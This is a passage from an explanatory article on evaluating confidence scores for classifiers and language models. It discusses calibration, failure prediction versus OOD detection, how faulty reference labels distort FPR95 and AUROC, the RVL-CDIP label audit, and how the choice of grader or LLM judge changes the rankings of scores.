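| 0.931 | 0.931 | Yes | 50% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | Yes | 91% | 13% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | No | 91% | 13% |

The first score gives every prediction a confidence of 93.1%, and 93.1% of the predictions are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. But because every prediction has the same score, no threshold can separate correct predictions from errors. The second score is also perfectly calibrated, and it separates correct predictions from errors well. The third is badly calibrated but has the same AUROC and FPR95 as the second, because it ranks the photographs in the same order.

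Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Ashukha and colleagues point out that a model can minimise ECE by giving every class the same probability for every input. With ten equally common classes, its confidence would always be 10% and its accuracy about 10%, so ECE would be close to zero.

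Zhu and colleagues describe the difference in terms of the loss of a probability forecast. Part of this loss comes from poor calibration and part from "grouping". Grouping loss arises when inputs with the same score have different chances of being classified correctly, as the clear and blurred photographs do under the first score. A method can reduce the calibration loss while increasing the grouping loss.

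They argue that mixup, label smoothing and similar methods reduce overconfidence by lowering confidence in general, including for correct predictions, and so erase information about which images are hard. In the 2023 study, mixup and label smoothing improved the ResNet110's ECE over all predictions but worsened it for the correct ones.

A network can be well calibrated without this drawback. Zhu and colleagues combined two training techniques for finding a "flat minimum", a setting of the network's weights where small changes barely affect the loss. One averages the weights from different points in training. The other trains the network to do well even after a small harmful change to its weights.

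For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the combination lowered ECE from 3.83% to 0.45%, FPR95 from 43.33% to 39.37% and AURC from 0.00952 to 0.00533. Accuracy barely changed, from 94.30% to 94.36%, so the objection about different classifiers hardly applies here. At a 95% true-positive rate, the number of errors the system accepted fell from about 247 to about 222.

### Why results on OOD images don't carry over

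The scores that did worse than MSP at detecting errors were mostly designed for OOD detection, where they do better. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*, tested them with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over six sets of OOD images:

| Score | FPR95 for errors (ResNet110) | FPR95 for OOD images (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| ODIN | 59.3% | 36.2% |
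| Energy score | 53.9% | 35.2% |
| ReAct | 69.7% | 34.6% |
| Largest logit | 53.0% | 35.1% |

The networks differ, and the two studies may not use the same positive class, so values in different columns aren't directly comparable. But within the columns, MSP clearly ranks best of the five scores for detecting errors and worst for detecting OOD images.

The main reason is that the two tasks draw their negative cases from different sources. In OOD detection with familiar images as positives, the benchmark's designer chooses the negatives, such as photographs of house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. In failure prediction, the negatives are the classifier's own errors, and many of them are ordinary images that resemble two known classes.

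Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by comparing the best possible rule for each task. To detect errors, a system should reject an input when the probability of its most likely class is low. To detect OOD inputs, it should reject an input that is much less typical of the familiar data than of the unfamiliar data.

A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose each input is a single number from one of two equally common classes. One class is normally distributed around −2 and the other around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An input of 0 is equally likely to belong to either class, so any label for it has a 50% chance of being wrong. An input of 3.7 almost certainly belongs to the class centered on 2.

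If OOD inputs are spread evenly over the whole range, the best OOD score depends only on the input's density in the familiar data. That density is 0.054 at 0 and 0.047 at 3.7, so the OOD rule gives more confidence to the input at 0, where both classes are equally likely, than to the one at 3.7, where the prediction is nearly certain. At 6, the OOD rule would reject the input because the density is only 0.00007, but the rule for errors would accept it because the probability of the second class is almost exactly 1.

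The rules give the same result on some inputs. An OOD input that falls between the two classes also has a low probability for its most likely class, which helps explain why MSP is a reasonable baseline for both tasks.

Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark gives independent evidence of the same conflict. On CIFAR-100, the largest logit had a lower AURC than MSP for new classes from TinyImageNet (0.270 against 0.321), but a higher one for ordinary test images (0.0876 against 0.0702). OOD methods did best when the new classes were far from the known ones, but that advantage mostly disappeared when the new classes were close. The softmax baselines did better on corrupted images and new sub-classes.

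OOD detection is in one respect easier to compare across classifiers. Ashukha and colleagues note that the images and their labels are the same for every model, because an image's source doesn't depend on any classifier's predictions. They make an exception for adversarial images, which an attacker usually creates separately for each model. Two classifiers tested on the same OOD images can therefore have comparable FPR95 values, but those values are weak evidence of how well a user could detect either classifier's errors on familiar images.

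Later work has moved towards testing both kinds of failure together. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* adopts the wider task from Jaeger and colleagues, in which a system should accept correct predictions on ordinary and altered images and reject everything else, including inputs from new classes. It reports that OOD methods are poorly suited to this task. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* also tests both kinds of failure together.

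FPR95 on a combined test set also depends on how many OOD images the designer includes. Suppose that, at the 95% threshold, one score accepts 40% of errors and 10% of OOD images, while another accepts 30% of errors and 20% of OOD images. If the test set has 500 errors and 500 OOD images, both scores have an FPR95 of 25%. With 9,500 OOD images and the same number of errors, the first score's FPR95 is 11.5% and the second's is 20.5%. With 100 OOD images, the first score's is 35% and the second's is 28.3%. Reporting the rates for errors and OOD images separately avoids this dependence.

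## Wrong reference labels and graded answers from language models

Researchers call a prediction correct when it agrees with a reference label, but some reference labels are wrong. A correct prediction counts as an error when its label is wrong.

### What a faulty label does to FPR95

Wrong reference labels can raise measured FPR95 even when the classifier and its scores stay the same. Suppose a classifier makes 9,200 correct predictions and 800 errors, and the system accepts 380 of the errors, for an FPR95 of 47.5%. If 2% of the correct predictions are randomly mislabeled as errors, they add 184 predictions to the 800 real errors. The system accepts about 175 of the 184, or 95%, because they are ordinary correct predictions. The threshold stays the same, since random removal doesn't change the distribution of scores among the remaining correct predictions. Measured FPR95 therefore rises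 to (380 + 175) / 984, or 56%.

If s is the share of apparent errors that are really correct predictions, then:

measured FPR95 = (1 − s) × true FPR95 + s × 95%

The same 2% of faulty labels does the most damage to the most accurate classifiers, which have few real errors to outweigh the false ones. For 10,000 predictions and a true FPR95 of 47.5%, the results are:

| Accuracy | Real errors | Correct predictions marked wrong | Measured FPR95 |
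|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 160 | 51% |
| 92% | 800 | 184 | 56% |
| 99% | 100 | 198 | 79% |

At 99% accuracy, two thirds of the apparent errors are correct predictions.

AUROC falls too, because a randomly chosen correct prediction outranks another one only half the time. In the 92% case, a true AUROC of 91.5% would be measured as about 84%. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for labels that flip in either direction with probability p: measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p. The formula is right when correct and wrong predictions are equally common, but it understates the drop when errors are rare. With 8% errors and p = 2%, it gives 90% instead of about 84%.

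### Random and systematic label errors

Random label errors affect every confidence score on the same classifier by the same formula, so they don't change which score is best in a large test set, but systematic label errors can. Suppose two scores both have a true FPR95 of 47.5%, and the same 184 correct predictions have wrong labels. If the first score ranks those predictions highest, its measured FPR95 is about 57%. If the second ranks them lowest among the correct predictions, its measured FPR95 is below 39%, because the system rejects all 184 and they are counted as caught errors.

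AUROC is more sensitive than FPR95 to wrong labels on confident predictions. For the first score, a true AUROC of 91.5% would be measured as about 74%, ten points lower than if the label errors were random.

A classifier can also learn a systematic mistake from its training labels. If the test labels contain the same mistake, the classifier's wrong predictions match them, and the researcher counts those predictions as correct.

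### An audit of 400,000 documents

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) measured how common wrong labels are in a standard test of document classification. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Its creators never published definitions of the categories, so the auditors wrote their own. Seven student volunteers then checked the label on every page over about two years, and the project lead reviewed each answer of "no" or "unsure".

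They found that about 10.5% of the labels were faulty. About 5.2% of all pages fitted none of the categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The share of faulty labels ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Most of the relabelled letters and invoices belonged in one other category: 84% of the letters were memos, and 87% of the invoices were budgets.

The model with the best published accuracy on RVL-CDIP, 98.8%, disagrees with about 480 of the 40,000 test labels. The audit found 4,317 faulty labels in the test set, so the model must have reproduced at least 3,800 of them, including some on pages with more than one acceptable category. When a page fits no category, a low confidence score is appropriate, but it would be penalised if the prediction matched the faulty label and so counted as correct.

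The apparent errors are also unreliable. Larson and Leach trained eleven models on the original labels. Among the test pages where a model's prediction differed from the label, 38% to 53% had a faulty or uncertain label, depending on the model. An FPR95 calculated on those pages would partly measure how the score behaves on badly labeled pages.

Confident learning, an automated check, missed most of the wrong labels. It flags a label when a model's predicted probabilities disagree with it strongly enough. It estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of test labels were wrong, while the manual review found 11.8%, counting unsure ones. The pages it flagged included only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels. The method assumes that mistakes are rare, but here the same mistakes recurred in the training and test sets, so the models learned them and were confident in them. Confident learning found the fewest bad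 labels when it used predictions from LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models.

### When a language model chooses from fixed labels

A language model can classify text without being trained for the task if its instructions list the permitted labels. This is called zero-shot classification. Each output either matches the reference label or does not, so the measures apply as they do to an image classifier.

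The datasets in Cook and Song's comparison of confidence scores, mentioned earlier, had 3 to 151 labels each. The tasks included sorting bank customers' questions by purpose and judging whether evidence supports a claim. These are some of the mean AUROCs, which leave out the two Llama models:

| Confidence score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Total probability of the label's words, compared with the other labels | 76.4% |
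| Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 74.1% |
| Percentage stated after the answer | 65.8% |
| One of five levels, stated after the answer | 63.6% |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 56.9% |
| No confidence score | 50.0% |

Mean accuracy was between 72.2% and 72.4% in every row, so differences in accuracy can't explain the gaps. The score in the first row is the largest probability over the permitted labels, so it works much like MSP. Replacing each label with a single letter made classification faster and left AUROC about as high, but lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

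The 50% in the last row comes from how Cook and Song handled missing values. They set the confidence to 100% when a method gave none or gave one that the program couldn't read, and they counted unreadable answers as wrong. A badly formatted response can therefore become an error with 100% confidence, which the system accepts at any threshold.

This probably made little difference in their study. The smallest Gemma model produced unreadable output 0.22% of the time, which is less than 1% of the errors of a classifier with 72% accuracy. For a classifier with 98% accuracy, the same rate would be 11% of the errors and could add several points to FPR95. A paper should therefore state how many values were missing and what replaced them.

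### When the answer is free text

When a model answers in its own words, a grader has to decide whether the answer is correct. The grader can be a person, another language model (called a judge), or a program that compares the answer with a reference.

The strictest program is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it has the same wording as a reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares it with human judgement on 141 answers to factual questions, of which people judged 115 correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected all 26 wrong answers but also 48 correct ones, so 65% of the 74 answers it rejected were correct. If these 48 rejections were unrelated to the confidence score, a true FPR95 of 47.5% would appear as 78%.

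They also showed that the grader can change which score a developer uses. Two models stated a confidence for each answer, and the researchers adjusted these values to fit exact-match labels on other questions. They compared the original and adjusted values by Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The adjustment improved the Brier score by 0.239 under exact match but worsened it by 0.103 under human labels. At a threshold of 0.8, the adjustment rejected 57.4 more correct answers per 100 answers and only 7.8 more wrong ones.

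On a second set of questions, the adjusted confidence was worse by only 0.017 under human labels, and the 95% interval included zero. The Brier score also depends on calibration, so this experiment provides more evidence about the values of the confidence scores than about their order.

*The Illusion of Progress* tested the order directly. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) calculated AUROC for six confidence scores on two language models and three sets of questions, once with each of two graders. One was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order, and counted an answer as correct above 0.3. The other was GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge. For the model Mistral on questions from Google searches, four of the scores had these AUROCs:

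| Confidence score | ROUGE-L | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (a measure of the model's internal activations) | 92.5% | 67.8% |
| EigenScore (agreement between activations for several answers) | 87.3% | 66.9% |
| Perplexity (from the average log-probability of the answer's tokens) | 85.2% | 58.4% |
| Semantic entropy (how much several answers differ in meaning) | 83.6% | 72.9% |

Semantic entropy ranked fourth of the six under ROUGE-L and first under the judge. Perplexity's score fell by 27 points, which the paper describes as a 45.9% drop by dividing by the lower value. Dividing by the original value gives 31%. For Llama on trivia questions, however, perplexity's score rose from 73.3% to 78.9%.

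Three people checked 200 of the Mistral answers. The judge's agreement with them was 0.723, and ROUGE-L's was 0.142. These values support using the judge when the two graders conflict, but they don't show how often either is right overall, because the sample deliberately included cases where the graders disagreed.

### When the grader and the score share a bias

Answer length can affect both the grader and the confidence score. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". One of its six words matches, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1. ROUGE-L usually combines these into an F1 of 2/7, or about 0.29. This is below the threshold of 0.3, so the grader marks the correct answer wrong. The one-word answer "Paris" would have scored 1.

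If the confidence score is the probability of the whole answer and each word has a probability of 0.9, the one-word answer gets 0.90 and the six-word answer gets 0.53. The score appears to predict an error, but both the score and the grade differ between the two answers only because of length.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of grader matters, using eight types of score, seven graders, four models and four datasets. Changing only the grader changed both the AUROCs and the ranking of the scores. Length alone was a competitive score under graders that compare words or overall similarity, but it ranked last under language-model judges. These judges also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers, each checked by four people.

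Grading errors unrelated to the scores provably pull each score's AUROC towards 50% but preserve the scores' ranking, as long as the grader is better than chance. If the grader tends to accept the answers a score is confident in, whether or not they are correct, it inflates that score's AUROC.

Answer length can still be informative. When Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged results over several judges, length was among the three best scores in 31% of their comparisons, compared with 12.5% for perplexity. Longer answers may really be wrong more often on some questions, so a good result for length doesn't prove that the grader is biased.

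A language model that grades answers may share other biases with the confidence score being evaluated. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model for both grading and confidence, because it may mark its own wrong answers as correct and also give them high confidence.

### Relabelling a sample

The easiest check is to relabel some of the apparent errors. In the example with 984 apparent errors, suppose a reviewer examines 100 at random and finds that 19 are correct predictions. Solving the earlier formula for the true FPR95 gives 47%, with a range of about 42% to 51% from sampling error in the 19% alone. The correction also assumes that the label errors are unrelated to the score. A reviewer who relabels all 984 can count the accepted errors directly and doesn't need that assumption.

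Checking only apparent errors misses wrong predictions that agree with wrong labels, which were common in RVL-CDIP, so a sample should also include apparent successes. Feng and colleagues had people label all 167 answers on which their graders disagreed and a random 233 of the other 831, then weighted each answer to correct for its chance of selection. The annotators saw only the question and the answer, so the graders' verdicts couldn't influence them.

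Even a careful check of a sample can miss recurring mistakes. An earlier study of RVL-CDIP by the same lead author checked 1,000 training pages per category and found 9.8% of labels faulty, while the full review found 10.45% in the training set. Larson and Leach suggest that annotators notice some patterns only after seeing many pages.

### Using several graders

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating AUROC separately with several judges and instructions, then averaging the results. The standard deviation of the estimate could reach 4 points with one judge, and using four judges roughly halved it. For tasks such as programming and mathematics, they recommend problems whose answers a program can check exactly.

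Averaging marks from more judges reduces random disagreement but not mistakes that all the judges make. Feng and colleagues found 26 answers that were factually correct but didn't match the incomplete references. Judges who saw only the references gave them average marks of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges with facts from Wikipedia gave 0.65 to 0.78.

Different kinds of judge can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), subtitled "Wrong in the Same Places", compares a classifier's wrong verdicts with those of language models. When the classifier judged how engaging a chatbot's replies were, 83% of its verdicts on 59 test pairs were wrong, with a mean confidence of 0.72. The AUROC of that confidence was only 52%, so rejecting the least confident verdicts would hardly have helped.

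Papers should report results under each grader as well as the average. Otherwise, a researcher can choose the grader that favours a particular score. When Ielanskyi and colleagues did this on purpose, perplexity reached the top three in 44% of comparisons instead of 12.5%. Choosing the main grader before seeing the results prevents this kind of selection, and reporting results for each grader shows whether the ranking depends on that choice.
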